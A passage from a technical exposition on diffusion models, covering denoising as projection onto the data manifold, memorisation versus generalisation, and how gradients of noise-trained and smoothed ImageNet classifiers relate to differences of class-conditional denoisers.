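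The same holds for any smooth surface. The overview *Denoising* (2024) describes small-noise denoising as projection onto the local tangent, the flat space that touches the surface at a point. Kharitenko and colleagues proved that, at a point on the surface, the Jacobian tends to the matrix that keeps the part of a vector along the tangent space and removes the rest. This matrix has k eigenvalues equal to 1 and d − k equal to 0.

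The second-order form of Tweedie's formula gives each eigenvalue as the remaining variance of the clean image in that direction, divided by σ². This variance is about σ² along the surface. It is smaller across the surface by a factor of order (σ/reach)², according to *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026). For the circle, which has reach 1, the eigenvalue across the surface is 0.005 at σ = 0.1, or half of σ². Srinivas and colleagues proved a related result for classifiers. They showed that a classifier is insensitive to very small noise across the surface exactly when its input gradient lies along the surface.

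Eleven years or more before most of this work, Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, had reached a similar picture by studying autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They showed that training one to remove a little Gaussian noise is nearly the same as minimising

E[ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂r/∂x‖² ],

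where r(x) is the reconstruction of a clean image x and the second term is the sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian. The second term favours a reconstruction that doesn't respond to its input at all. The first prevents this wherever training images differ from one another, so r stays sensitive along the surface and becomes flat across it.

Their theorems, however, concern data with a smooth density. The best reconstruction is then x + σ² ∇ log p(x) plus smaller terms, which for a fixed x tends to x as the noise vanishes, whereas for data on a surface it tends to π(x). The two results are consistent if the surface has some thickness. If the data have a Gaussian spread s across a flat surface, the ideal denoiser multiplies a point's distance from the surface by s²/(s² + σ²). With s = 0.01, this factor is about 0.01 at σ = 0.1, 0.5 at σ = 0.01 and 0.99 at σ = 0.001. Denoising therefore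 acts as a projection when the noise is large compared with the thickness of the data and small compared with the reach.

### How far a noisy photograph is from the surface

The limit above keeps x fixed while σ shrinks, but a typical noisy photograph's distance from the surface depends on σ. The noise has length about σ√d, and its component along the surface has length only about σ√k. For a CIFAR-10 photograph with σ = 0.1 and k = 20, one of the earlier estimates, these lengths are 5.5 and 0.45. Adding noise therefore moves an image almost straight off the surface, and the nearest point on the surface is close to the original image.

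Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, made this precise. If σ√d is below roughly the reach, the distance between the nearest point and the original image is very likely to be at most about √(k/d) times the distance to the surface, or 8% of it here. Nobody knows the reach of the surface of photographs, but the condition is conservative. For example, a circle of radius 1 still has a reach of 1 in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but noise perpendicular to its plane doesn't change which point is nearest, however large that noise is.

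Permenter and Yuan also considered very strong noise. When σ√d is much larger than the diameter of the whole data set, any weighted average of the data is close to the nearest data point, relative to the distance from the noisy point to the data. This is a weak sense of "close", since even a grey blur meets it, but it is enough to give the right direction towards the data. Most diffusion models start with σ√d at 50 to 100 times the diameter.

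On this view, generating an image amounts to gradient descent on the squared distance to the data. A common deterministic sampler, DDIM, moves the image a fraction of the way towards the denoiser's output at each step and lowers σ by the same fraction. If the output is exactly the nearest data point, each move is a gradient step on ½ dist(x)². The direction to that point also stays the same as the image moves straight towards it, so successive denoiser outputs should nearly agree. Permenter and Yuan therefore used the previous step's output to correct each step, and they also changed the sequence of noise levels. Together, the two changes improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 16.86 to 3.79 with ten steps on CIFAR-10 and the same trained denoiser. Changing only the noise levels improved it to 13.25.

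### Reading the surface from trained networks

If a trained network's score points at the surface, we can use it to count the surface's dimensions. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, first proved that the angle between the ideal score and the direction to the nearest point on the surface goes to zero as the noise vanishes. They then made 4d slightly noisy copies of a data point and computed the network's score at each. These vectors should fill the d − k directions perpendicular to the surface and have almost no component in the k directions along it. A singular value decomposition, which measures how strongly the vectors extend in each direction, shows a sharp drop between the two groups. The number of directions after the drop is the estimate of k.

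On data of known dimension, the estimates were close. For spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions in a 100-dimensional space, they were 11 and 51. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, the estimate was 1, while a standard linear method gave 98. For synthetic images of blurred spots with 10, 20 and 100 adjustable quantities, the estimates were 12, 21 and 98. An estimator based on distances between neighbouring images gave only 35 to 40 in the last case.

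For MNIST's handwritten digits, the score-based estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, while the neighbour-based method gave about 14 for the whole collection. The true number is unknown. As a check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders with internal representations of different sizes and found little improvement beyond a size of about 152. This suggests that neighbour-based estimates, including the one of about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class, may be far too low. But a trained network's errors could also inflate the score-based estimates, if the network fails to flatten some of the directions across the surface.

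Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) found errors of this kind in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They examined the Jacobians of trained denoisers that had no additive constants, so the output was exactly the Jacobian times the input. If the Jacobian is also symmetric, as it approximately was in their networks, the denoiser splits the noisy image into perpendicular patterns and multiplies each by its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 1 preserves a pattern, including its noise, and an eigenvalue of 0 removes it.

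In one experiment they trained a denoiser on 100,000 images of a disk, each 80×80 pixels. The images varied only in the disk's two coordinates, its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background, so they lay on a five-dimensional surface. At low noise, an ideal denoiser should therefore have five eigenvalues near 1 and the rest near 0. Its expected squared error should be 5σ², compared with 6,400σ² in the noisy image. The trained network's five leading patterns closely matched the expected ones, but it also preserved part of the noise in other patterns, which were waves along the disk's edge and across the background. The number of these extra patterns grew as the noise fell, so the error decreased more slowly than σ².

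Kadkhodaie and colleagues found similar waves in a denoiser trained on faces, following contours and filling smooth regions. They concluded that their convolutional networks tend to use such patterns whether or not they suit the data. This tendency helps with some images. On synthetic pictures made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, which such patterns suit in theory, the error fell at the best possible rate. Performance was much worse when they scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way, which removes the smooth regions but leaves the problem equally hard in principle.

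*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) provides further evidence for the preference in convolutional denoisers, but transformer denoisers did not appear to share it. The effect of the surface's shape is not well understood. According to *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026), earlier theory had largely left open how curvature and boundaries affect diffusion models.

### The nearest training image

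There is a serious objection to all of this. No one trains on a whole surface, and the exact minimiser of the training loss only ever returns a weighted average of the training images:

D_σ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)),

where the xᵢ are the training images. The projection argument then applies to these isolated points instead of a surface. As σ goes to 0, the exact optimum returns the nearest training image, and all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian tend to 0, including those along the surface.

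For an example of when this matters, take eight training points spaced evenly around the circle, and let x be at radius 1.3, 20 degrees from one training point and 25 degrees from the next. At σ = 0.5, the output of the exact denoiser for the eight points is within 0.01 of the output for the full circle. At σ = 0.1, the nearer training point has 99% of the weight, and the output is 0.34 away from the correct point. Eight examples are enough at the higher noise level because each blurred point overlaps its neighbours.

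More examples would fill the gaps on a circle, but a surface with many dimensions would need impractically many. To keep neighbouring examples about σ apart on a k-dimensional surface, the number of examples must grow like σ^(−k). With k = 20, halving the noise level multiplies the number needed by about a million.

With photographs, the exactly optimal denoiser copies training images even at high noise. Suppose a training photograph is a distance of 10 from its closest neighbour in the training set, and we add noise of level 0.5 to it. The odds favouring the original over that neighbour are typically e^(100/0.5) = e²⁰⁰ to 1, so the denoiser returns the original almost perfectly. Given a noisy photograph from outside the training set, it usually returns a training photograph instead of the original. A diffusion model built from this denoiser could only reproduce its training set.

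Permenter and Yuan tested the projection approximation with this exact denoiser, using the CIFAR-10 training set as the surface. In 10,000 runs of the sampler, the denoiser's output differed from the nearest training image by at most about 10% of the input's distance to that image. This confirms that the approximation works in practice for a finite set, but a denoiser that projects perfectly onto the training set has learned nothing about other photographs. To be useful, a denoiser must instead interpolate correctly between training images.

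### When networks memorise and when they generalise

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers with 7.6 million weights on sets of 1 to 100,000 face images, each 80×80 pixels. With 1 or 10 training faces, the error on new faces was high and did not depend on the noise level, as one would expect from a denoiser that returns a stored face. With 100,000 faces, the error was the same on training and new faces at every noise level.

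They also split the data into two sets with no face in common, trained a network on each, and generated an image with each network from the same starting noise. With up to 100 faces per set, each network produced a near-copy of one of its own training faces. With 1,000, the results were distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same new face, which did not resemble the closest face in either set. The exact optima for the two sets would have generated no image in common, so both networks must have departed from them in almost the same way.

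Whether a diffusion model memorises its training images also depends on how long it is trained. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, used experiments and theory to identify two times in training. The first is when the model begins to generate good images, and it does not depend on the size of the training set. The second is when the model begins to memorise, and it grows in proportion to the number of training images. If that number exceeds a threshold that depends on the model, overfitting disappears however long training continues. Otherwise, the model generalises only if training stops early enough.

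Kharitenko and colleagues provide evidence that a trained denoiser can find the surface between its training examples. They trained one on 20,000 random orthogonal matrices, which form a smooth surface whose exact shape is known, and then searched that surface for the matrix with the lowest value of a cost function. The denoiser kept the search near the surface, and its Jacobian turned the gradient of the cost into a direction along it. The search reached lower costs than any training matrix, so the denoiser was not simply returning the nearest one. Results improved as they lowered σ. Their guarantees require the learned denoiser and its Jacobian to be accurate everywhere near the surface, but training controls only the denoiser's average error.

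This check isn't possible for photographs, because nobody knows the true surface. The two face networks agreed, which shows that their scores no longer depended on which faces they were trained on, but the scores could still be wrong, since two networks of the same design can share the same error. In the disk experiment, for example, the network had plenty of training data and still preserved noise that an ideal denoiser would have removed.

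## The gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images

The gradient of a classifier trained on noisy images is related to a denoiser, even though the classifier trains on labels and its loss contains no clean pixels. Given a noisy image, the optimal denoiser under squared error outputs the average clean image, and the optimal classifier under cross-entropy outputs the average label, which is the probability of each class. The gradient of the logarithm of a class's probability is the score of noisy images in that class minus the score of all noisy images.

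### The best classifier for noisy images

The usual loss is *cross-entropy*: if a network gives probability q(y|x) to the correct label y, the loss is −log q(y|x). In Gaussian augmentation, the trainer minimises the average of this loss over noisy images x,

E[ −log q(y|x) ].

Fix a noisy image x. Clean images with different labels could have produced it, so let p_σ(y|x) be the probability that the label was y. The expected loss at x is

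−Σ_y p_σ(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(x) + KL( p_σ(·|x) ‖ q(·|x) ).

Here H(x) is the entropy of the label given x, which measures how uncertain the label is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The network affects only the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q(y|x) = p_σ(y|x) for every class. A sufficiently flexible network trained on enough data will therefore approach the posterior p_σ(y|x). *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (2023) uses the same equivalence to train a two-class classifier for many noise levels.

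This posterior is the average of p(y|x₀) over the clean images x₀ that could have produced x, with the same weights the ideal denoiser uses to average their pixels, so it is a kind of denoised label.

Bayes' rule gives p_σ(y|x) = p_σ(x|y) p(y) / p_σ(x), where p(y) is the share of images in class y. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes p(y), which does not depend on x:

∇ log p_σ(y|x) = ∇ log p_σ(x|y) − ∇ log p_σ(x).

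By Tweedie's formula, the first score is (D_σ(x,y) − x)/σ² and the second is (D_σ(x) − x)/σ². The noisy image x cancels, which leaves

∇ log p_σ(y|x) = (D_σ(x,y) − D_σ(x))/σ².

### A difference between two averages

The right-hand side contains only averages of clean images. Suppose x is a noisy photograph of a dog and y is "truck". Then D_σ(x,y) is the average of the truck images that could have produced x, while D_σ(x) is close to the original photograph of the dog. The ideal gradient therefore points from the dog to the truck, so following it adds truck features and removes dog features. Following the gradients of robust classifiers has much the same effect in practice.

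We can check the identity with the two-value example. Let class +1 contain only the clean value +1 and class −1 only −1, with equal shares, σ = 0.5 and x = 0.2. The average clean value is 1 in class +1 and, as before, 0.664 over both classes. The difference divided by σ² is 0.336/0.25, or about 1.34. The posterior probability of +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−8x)), which is 0.832 at x = 0.2. The derivative of its logarithm, the other side of the identity, is 8 × (1 − 0.832), also about 1.34.

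| Noisy value x | Probability of class +1 | Score of class +1 | Score of all data | Gradient of the log-probability of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | nearly 0 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| −1 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | 0.003 | 8.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 3.20 | 1.86 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0 | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1.5 | nearly 1 | −2.00 | −2.00 | nearly 0 |

At x = 1.5, the score points back toward the data, but the classifier's gradient has almost vanished because the classifier is nearly certain of the label. The same happens in general, because D_σ(x) is the average of the class denoisers D_σ(x,y), weighted by p_σ(y|x), and so approaches D_σ(x,y) as the classifier becomes certain of y. The gradient of the log-odds between two classes a and b does not vanish in this way. It is (D_σ(x,a) − D_σ(x,b))/σ², which is 8 everywhere in the example.

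The identity also limits how steep the ideal classifier can be. The two averages cannot be farther apart than the two most distant clean images, so the gradient's length is at most that distance divided by σ². In the example, the limit is 2/0.25 = 8, and the gradient comes close to it at −1.

The same relation has a pixel-by-pixel form. Differentiating the average label in the way that gave the denoiser's Jacobian yields

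∇p_σ(y|x) = Cov[ p(y|x₀), x₀ | x ]/σ².

The gradient at each pixel is the covariance between the label and that pixel's clean value, given the noisy image. The gradient is zero where the clean value is certain or is uncorrelated with the label, given that image.

### Cancellation across the data

Suppose that all clean images, of every class, lie in one flat subspace. Both averages then lie in it too, so their difference has no component perpendicular to it. Each score does have a perpendicular component, which points back to the subspace and has length equal to the distance from the subspace divided by σ². This component is the same in both scores, so it cancels exactly in their difference, at every noise level and every point.

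For example, if we add a second pixel that is always 0 in clean data, and the noisy image is (0.2, 0.4), then the second component of both scores is −0.4/0.25 = −1.6, and the classifier's gradient is (1.34, 0). Training on clean data would not produce this zero, because the second pixel would always be 0 and the network's output could depend on it in any way without affecting the loss. With noise, the second pixel varies at random and contains no information about the label, so any dependence on it raises the loss.

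The subspace has to contain every class. If cats lay in one plane and dogs in a parallel plane, the gradient could point straight from one plane to the other.

On a curved surface, the cancellation is only approximate. If all classes share the surface and have smooth, positive densities on it, the factor exp(−dist(x)²/(2σ²)) in the low-noise formula for the noisy density is the same for every class, so it drops out of the posterior, as does the effect of curvature. The posterior is then approximately p(y|π(x)), the label probability at the nearest clean point. Its gradient lies along the surface at that point and stays bounded as the noise falls, whereas the score grows like dist(x)/σ².

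If the classes lie on separate surfaces, the clean image nearest to a noisy image is different for each class. The gradient is then close to the vector from the nearest clean image of any class to the nearest clean image of class y, divided by σ², and it usually grows as σ shrinks. Photographs are probably closer to this case, since hardly any image is equally likely to show a truck or a dog.

### How much of the score a classifier learns

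Gaussian augmentation and denoising score matching with labels have linked optima, but they are not the same method. The identity would exactly connect an ideal denoiser for class y, an ideal denoiser for all classes and an ideal classifier.

But denoising score matching penalises squared error in a vector with one component per pixel value, while cross-entropy penalises the divergence between two lists of class probabilities. A small error in one does not guarantee a small error in the other.

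Even a perfect classifier contains only differences of scores. In the two-pixel example, drawing the second clean pixel from a different distribution, still independent of the first pixel and the label, would change the score in that pixel but not the ideal classifier. More generally, multiplying every class density by the same function of x changes all the scores but leaves the posterior unchanged. An ideal classifier therefore need not contain any information about what its classes have in common, such as smooth skies or sharp edges.

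Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, pointed out that no classifier can match the class-conditional scores for every class. Class probabilities add up to 1 at every image, so their gradients add up to zero. But the gradients of the class densities, weighted by the share of each class, add up to the gradient of the whole density, which is generally not zero. In the identity, subtracting ∇ log p_σ(x) makes the gradients of the class probabilities add up to zero.

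The identity holds at one noise level at a time. A *noise-conditional classifier* trains on images with many noise levels and receives the level as an extra input. It can therefore approximate a separate posterior for each level. Without that input, the classifier approximates a posterior that mixes the noise levels, and the conversion to denoised images fails, as it does for a denoiser that isn't given the level.

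A fixed training set causes the same problem for classifiers as for denoisers, because the classifier that exactly minimises cross-entropy computes the posterior for the noisy training images alone. At σ = 0.5, it assigns almost all probability to the correct label of a noisy training photograph, and its gradient toward any other class points to the nearest training photograph in that class.

### What a small amount of noise adds to the loss

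Researchers were adding noise to training inputs long before anyone connected classifiers to diffusion models, because it often improved accuracy on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained this as a preference for smooth functions. Take a network with a single output f(x), a target t and a squared loss, and expand f(x₀ + ε) in powers of the noise. Terms linear in ε average to zero, and the average of ε_i ε_j is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. To second order, the loss is

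½ E[ (f − t)² ] + (σ²/2) E[ ‖∇f‖² + (f − t) Δf ],

where f and its derivatives are now taken at the clean input, and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f over all pixels.

The term with Δf can be negative without limit, so the expanded expression cannot itself serve as a training loss. Bishop noticed that the term nearly disappears at the minimum. There f(x) is the average target given x, apart from a correction of order σ², so f − t averages to almost nothing. This leaves the penalty (σ²/2) E‖∇f‖², which favours functions that change slowly. For cross-entropy with two classes, where f is the probability of the first class, the corresponding penalty is

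(σ²/2) E[ ‖∇f‖² / (f(1 − f)) ].

Training with noise and training with the penalty can have minimisers that differ by a term of order σ², although Bishop concluded that they agree up to smaller terms. The difference arises because a term in the loss can be zero at a minimum and still shift it. Suppose the clean inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the target is x². Ignoring terms smaller than σ², the best function for noisy inputs is x² + σ²(1 − 2x²), but the penalised loss gives x² + σ²(2 − 2x²). The penalty therefore gives the right value of the loss near the minimum but only approximates the function that training with noise finds.

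Pang and colleagues derived an expression that holds for any network and any positive noise level. Let R be the cross-entropy on noisy images, and hold the network's weights fixed while the noise variance σ² grows. Each class density then spreads like heat, at a rate of ½Δp_σ(x|y). Substituting this into the loss and integrating by parts once gives

dR/d(σ²) = ½ E[ ∇ log q(y|x) · ∇ log p_σ(x|y) ].

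(They write σ for the variance, so their version has σ in place of σ².) For small noise, the loss is therefore the clean cross-entropy plus σ² times this derivative at zero noise.

Pang and colleagues interpreted the added term as *gradient alignment*. Minimising an inner product pushes two vectors to point in opposite directions, so on this reading, training encourages the classifier's gradient to point in the direction of −∇ log p(x|y). They took this as further evidence, alongside a similar theorem they proved for adversarial training, that robust classifiers have something in common with generative models.

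The minus sign is a problem for this interpretation because −∇ log p(x|y) points away from probable images of class y. If a classifier's gradient had that direction, following it would raise the classifier's confidence in "truck" while making the image less like a truck. Following a perceptually aligned gradient makes the image more like the class, and the class-conditional score has a plus sign in the identity.

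A second integration by parts leads to a different interpretation. This calculation is not in Pang and colleagues' paper. Moving the remaining derivative from the density to the classifier gives

E[ ∇ log q(y|x) · ∇ log p_σ(x|y) ] = −E[ Δ log q(y|x) ] = E‖∇ log q(y|x)‖² − E[ Δq(y|x)/q(y|x) ].

Now suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated, in the strong sense that q(y|x) = p_σ(y|x) at every noisy image. Averaging Δq/q over the labels then gives the sum of Δq(y|x) over all classes, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Hence

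dR/d(σ²) = ½ E‖∇ log q(y|x)‖².

For a calibrated classifier, the alignment term is a penalty on the squared gradient. With two classes, it has the same form as Bishop's penalty, because averaging ‖∇ log q‖² over the two labels gives ‖∇f‖²/(f(1 − f)). In the two-value example at σ = 0.5, the average inner product and the average squared gradient are both 1.10. Since this is positive, the gradient and the class-conditional score point the same way on average. A network can reduce the term by shrinking its gradient, but reversing the gradient would make its probabilities wrong.

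Both interpretations start from the same correct theorem, and Pang and colleagues offered theirs only as a possible explanation. They also showed that subtracting a multiple of the clean loss from the noisy loss strengthens the added term, while the opposite combination reverses its sign. If the term is a penalty, reversing its sign rewards a calibrated classifier for steep gradients, which is unlikely to make it robust.

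Neither reading explains why the gradients of noise-trained classifiers look meaningful. A penalty makes gradients smaller, but small gradients can still be patternless. The expansion also requires noise that is small compared with the distance over which the classifier's output changes, but smoothed ImageNet classifiers use σ = 0.25 or more. At zero noise, the expansion requires the score of clean images, which does not exist if they lie on a surface. The identity has neither restriction, but it describes a classifier that training can only approximate.

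### Accurate probabilities with inaccurate gradients

Cross-entropy depends on a classifier's probabilities and not directly on their gradients, and two functions can have nearly equal values everywhere but very different slopes. In the two-value example with σ = 0.5, the ideal log-odds are 8x. Changing them to 8x + 0.1 sin(100x) adds a fine ripple and raises the cross-entropy from about 0.0604 to 0.0605. But the slope of the ripple reaches 10, more than the true slope of 8, and for about a fifth of all values of x, the gradient toward +1 has the wrong sign.

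In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) used such ripples to prove that low cross-entropy does not guarantee accurate gradients. In one test on 50-dimensional data, they multiplied the true probability of a class by 1 + sin(nx₁)/n wherever that probability was below 0.7. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the average divergence from the true probabilities fell from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With ripples of height 1/√n, the divergence also fell, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

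Adding noise during training does not remove ripples like these. It blurs the data, so the ideal posterior is smooth, but the loss still compares the network with that posterior separately at each noisy image. The accuracy of the gradient therefore depends on whether the network's design or the training process makes ripples unlikely. Averaging a network's outputs over noise at test time, by contrast, smooths the network itself.

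Sahu and colleagues showed how much smoothness is enough. They assumed that the data are bounded and that the first and second derivatives of the classifier's log-probability satisfy the same kind of bounds as those of the true posterior. The bound on the gradient has the same form as the one above, a distance between clean images divided by σ². Under these assumptions, if the average divergence is ε², the mean squared error of the gradient is at most of order dε/σ², ignoring logarithms and a factor for how rare the class is. They also constructed a case in which the error shrinks only in proportion to ε, so reducing the error tenfold can require reducing the divergence a hundredfold.

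This guarantee is weak for photographs because d is large and, as Sahu and colleagues acknowledge, typical deep networks may not satisfy some of the assumptions. Ma, Hu, Wang and Sun (2024) had already derived accurate gradients from smoothness, but Sahu and colleagues note that the earlier result requires the density to have a positive lower bound, which rules out regions where data are very rare.

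They also compared two noise-conditional classifiers of handwritten digits. The networks had the same layers, but one used smooth activation functions and the other used ones with corners, where the gradient jumps. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their cross-entropies were 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth network had much smaller gradients, and when they were used to steer a diffusion model toward a chosen digit, a separate classifier recognised that digit in the generated images more often. This is one comparison on simple images, but it shows that networks with nearly equal losses can have gradients of different quality.

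The identity is a better guide to the trained network's gradient at a noisy image than at a clean one. It holds at every point, including clean photographs, but training evaluates the loss only at noisy copies, which lie far from the original photograph. The network's gradient at the clean photograph therefore depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Training the gradient directly

In *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-Based Data Generation*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the gradient error in a case where the true gradient is known. Their data were points on two interlocking crescents in the plane, one per class, so they could compute both scores exactly by summing over the data. They trained a small noise-conditional classifier with cross-entropy and compared its gradients with the true ones. The average error was 0.190 for one class and 0.181 for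 the other. During training, the cross-entropy fell while the gradient error grew.

They measured the error at points spread evenly over a rectangle, including areas with few noisy training points. Cross-entropy gives these areas little weight, so part of the error may come from a lack of data there. But the network could do better, since adding a loss that targets the gradient reduced the error to 0.052 for both classes.

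The added loss, *denoising likelihood score matching*, is

½ E‖ ∇ log q(y|x) + ∇ log p_σ(x) − (x₀ − x)/σ² ‖².

Chao and colleagues' loss applies Vincent's argument to a classifier. Given x and y, the target (x₀ − x)/σ² averages to the class-conditional score ∇ log p_σ(x|y). The loss is therefore smallest when the classifier's gradient equals that score minus ∇ log p_σ(x), which is the gradient of the true log posterior. The squared error in the classifier's gradient is hard to compute directly, but Chao and colleagues proved that their loss differs from it only by a constant.

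The last two terms of the loss combine into −(x₀ − D_σ(x))/σ² by Tweedie's formula. The classifier's gradient is therefore trained to predict the error of a denoiser that isn't given the label. If the denoiser blurs a dog and a truck together, the gradient for "truck" should contain the truck features that the denoised image lacks. In the two-value example, the target for class +1 at x = 0.2 is (1 − 0.664)/0.25 ≈ 1.34, as before.

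The method needs a trained score network to supply ∇ log p_σ(x), and any error in that network shifts the target. The new loss was unstable on photographs when used alone, so Chao and colleagues combined it with cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues estimated the posterior's gradient as a difference of two learned scores, but the estimates had too much variance to be useful in training a classifier, and the group did not take the approach further.

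Nobody knows the true gradient for photographs, so Chao and colleagues tested their classifiers by using them to help generate images. Adding the classifier's gradient to a diffusion model's score should give the class-conditional score, by the identity. The added loss improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 4.10 to 2.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.52 to 3.86 on CIFAR-100.

The generated images also matched their intended classes better. When Chao and colleagues trained new classifiers only on generated images, the added loss raised accuracy from 38% to 58% for CIFAR-10 and from 15% to 28% for CIFAR-100. But the share of CIFAR-10 images judged realistic without regard to class fell slightly, from 67% to 65%.

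Another result suggests that the original gradients were inaccurate as well as weak. Halving the gradient of the classifier trained only with cross-entropy improved the Fréchet Inception Distance on CIFAR-10 from 4.10 to 3.22, although fewer images matched their class. Halving the gradient of the classifier trained with the added loss worsened the distance from 2.25 to 2.57. An accurate gradient should reproduce the data best at full strength, and only the second classifier's gradient did.

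*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes a classifier that learns to distinguish samples from two generative processes. The training target for its gradient doesn't use a score network. Besides cross-entropy, the loss includes adversarial examples and a term that adds a little Gaussian noise to samples from one process and trains the gradient to point opposite to that noise. This is simpler than subtracting a learned score, but it changes what the classifier learns. On average, the direction opposite to the noise follows a single score rather than the difference between two, so the gradient can gain a component toward the data that cross-entropy on noisy images leaves out.

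## Smoothed ImageNet classifiers: the 2019 image-synthesis experiment

If a network trained on noisy photographs comes close to the ideal posterior, following its gradient toward "truck" should add recognisable parts of a truck. Kaur and colleagues ran this experiment on ImageNet in 2019 for a different reason. Adversarially trained networks were known to have perceptually aligned gradients, and the team wanted to know whether a network made robust in another way would have them too. They took a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer convolutional network) that Cohen and colleagues had trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5, and smoothed it with noise of the same level.

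### Three hundred steps toward another class

A classifier computes one unrestricted number per class, called a *logit*, and its last layer, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Let ℓ_t(x) be the logit of the target class t, and x₀ the starting photograph. Kaur and colleagues looked for the image that solves

max over x of E[ ℓ_t(x + ε) ], subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ 40, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

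At each of 300 steps, they drew 20 noise vectors, averaged the gradients of ℓ_t at the 20 noisy copies of the image, and moved the image along that average. Whenever the image had moved further than 40 from the photograph, they pulled it back to that distance. A distance of 40 is far larger than any certified radius. It is an average change of about 0.10 per pixel value, or 26 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so the changes are easy to see.

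They repeated the procedure without the noise on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The images from the smoothed and adversarially trained networks had coherent features of the target class, but the ordinary network's images did not. The step size was 2.8 for the ordinary network and 0.7 for the other two, so the three were not compared under identical conditions.

They also generated pictures from random seeds instead of photographs, drawing each seed from a Gaussian fitted to the class, as Santurkar and colleagues had done with an adversarially trained network. The random seed makes the pictures vary, since gradient ascent from a fixed start on a fixed network always ends in the same picture. Some of the resemblance to the class also comes from the seed, because the fitted Gaussian already has the class's typical colours and rough layout. The pictures resembled their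 classes but often lacked global coherence. The picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes.

The posterior itself may explain the extra dishes. A second dish makes "solar dish" more probable, even though photographs rarely look like that. A class-conditional score would penalise such an improbable arrangement, but the ideal classifier need not, because it need not contain what all classes have in common.

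Ascent with the σ = 0.25 network scattered features of the target class over the image, while ascent with the σ = 1 network tended to produce a single, coherent object. The σ = 1 network gave better pictures even though it is the less accurate classifier.

A rough calculation suggests why more noise leads to larger features. Suppose a faint pattern changes each of n pixel values by 0.1, so its length is 0.1√n. A classifier can detect the pattern reliably only if this length is a few times σ. If the length must be three times σ, the pattern has to cover about 56 pixel values at σ = 0.25 and 900 at σ = 1. Strong noise therefore hides small, faint patterns, so the network has to classify by large or high-contrast ones, and its gradient should consist of those. Kaur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

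They judged all these pictures by eye. They reported neither an Inception Score nor a Fréchet Inception Distance, and no panel of viewers rated the images. But they chose the starting photographs and target classes at random in the larger sets of examples, which makes it less likely that they showed only successes.

### The gradient of an average

Let f(x) be the probability that the base network gives to some class, and f̂_σ(x) its average over noise. There are two ways to write the gradient of f̂_σ. One can differentiate inside the average, which gives an average of gradients:

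∇f̂_σ(x) = E[ ∇f(x + ε) ].

Or one can write the average as an integral over noisy copies z = x + ε,

f̂_σ(x) = ∫ f(z) N(z; x, σ²I) dz.

Now x appears only in the Gaussian, as it did in the derivation of Tweedie's formula, and the gradient of the Gaussian is the Gaussian times (z − x)/σ². Since z − x = ε,

∇f̂_σ(x) = E[ ε f(x + ε) ]/σ².

The two expressions are equal by Stein's lemma. The expression with ε does not use the gradient of f, so it also works when the base network outputs a vote for a single class. A tiny change to the image does not change the vote, except exactly on a decision boundary, so the gradient of f is zero almost everywhere and averaging it would wrongly give zero.

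Dividing by f̂_σ(x) and rearranging gives

x + σ² ∇ log f̂_σ(x) = E[ (x + ε) f(x + ε) ] / E[ f(x + ε) ].

The right-hand side is the average of the noisy copies, each weighted by the probability the base network gives it. This is Tweedie's formula with the classifier in place of the data density. But the average contains only noisy copies of one image and no photographs of trucks, and the formula holds for any f, even a network with random weights. Any information about trucks in a smoothed gradient must therefore come from the base network.

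In practice the version with ε is very noisy. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used both formulas to attack smoothed classifiers and found the attack based on ε quite weak, probably because its estimates vary too much. For a 224×224 photograph with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of one half, a single estimate has a typical length of about 550, while the true gradient cannot be longer than 0.80. Reducing the error to 0.80 would take an average over about 470,000 noisy copies. Kaur and colleagues averaged gradients instead, and 20 copies were enough.

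### How fast a smoothed classifier can change

The limit of 0.80 follows because moving an image by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(f̂_σ) by at most r/σ, whatever the base network. This means Φ⁻¹(f̂_σ) is *Lipschitz* with constant 1/σ.

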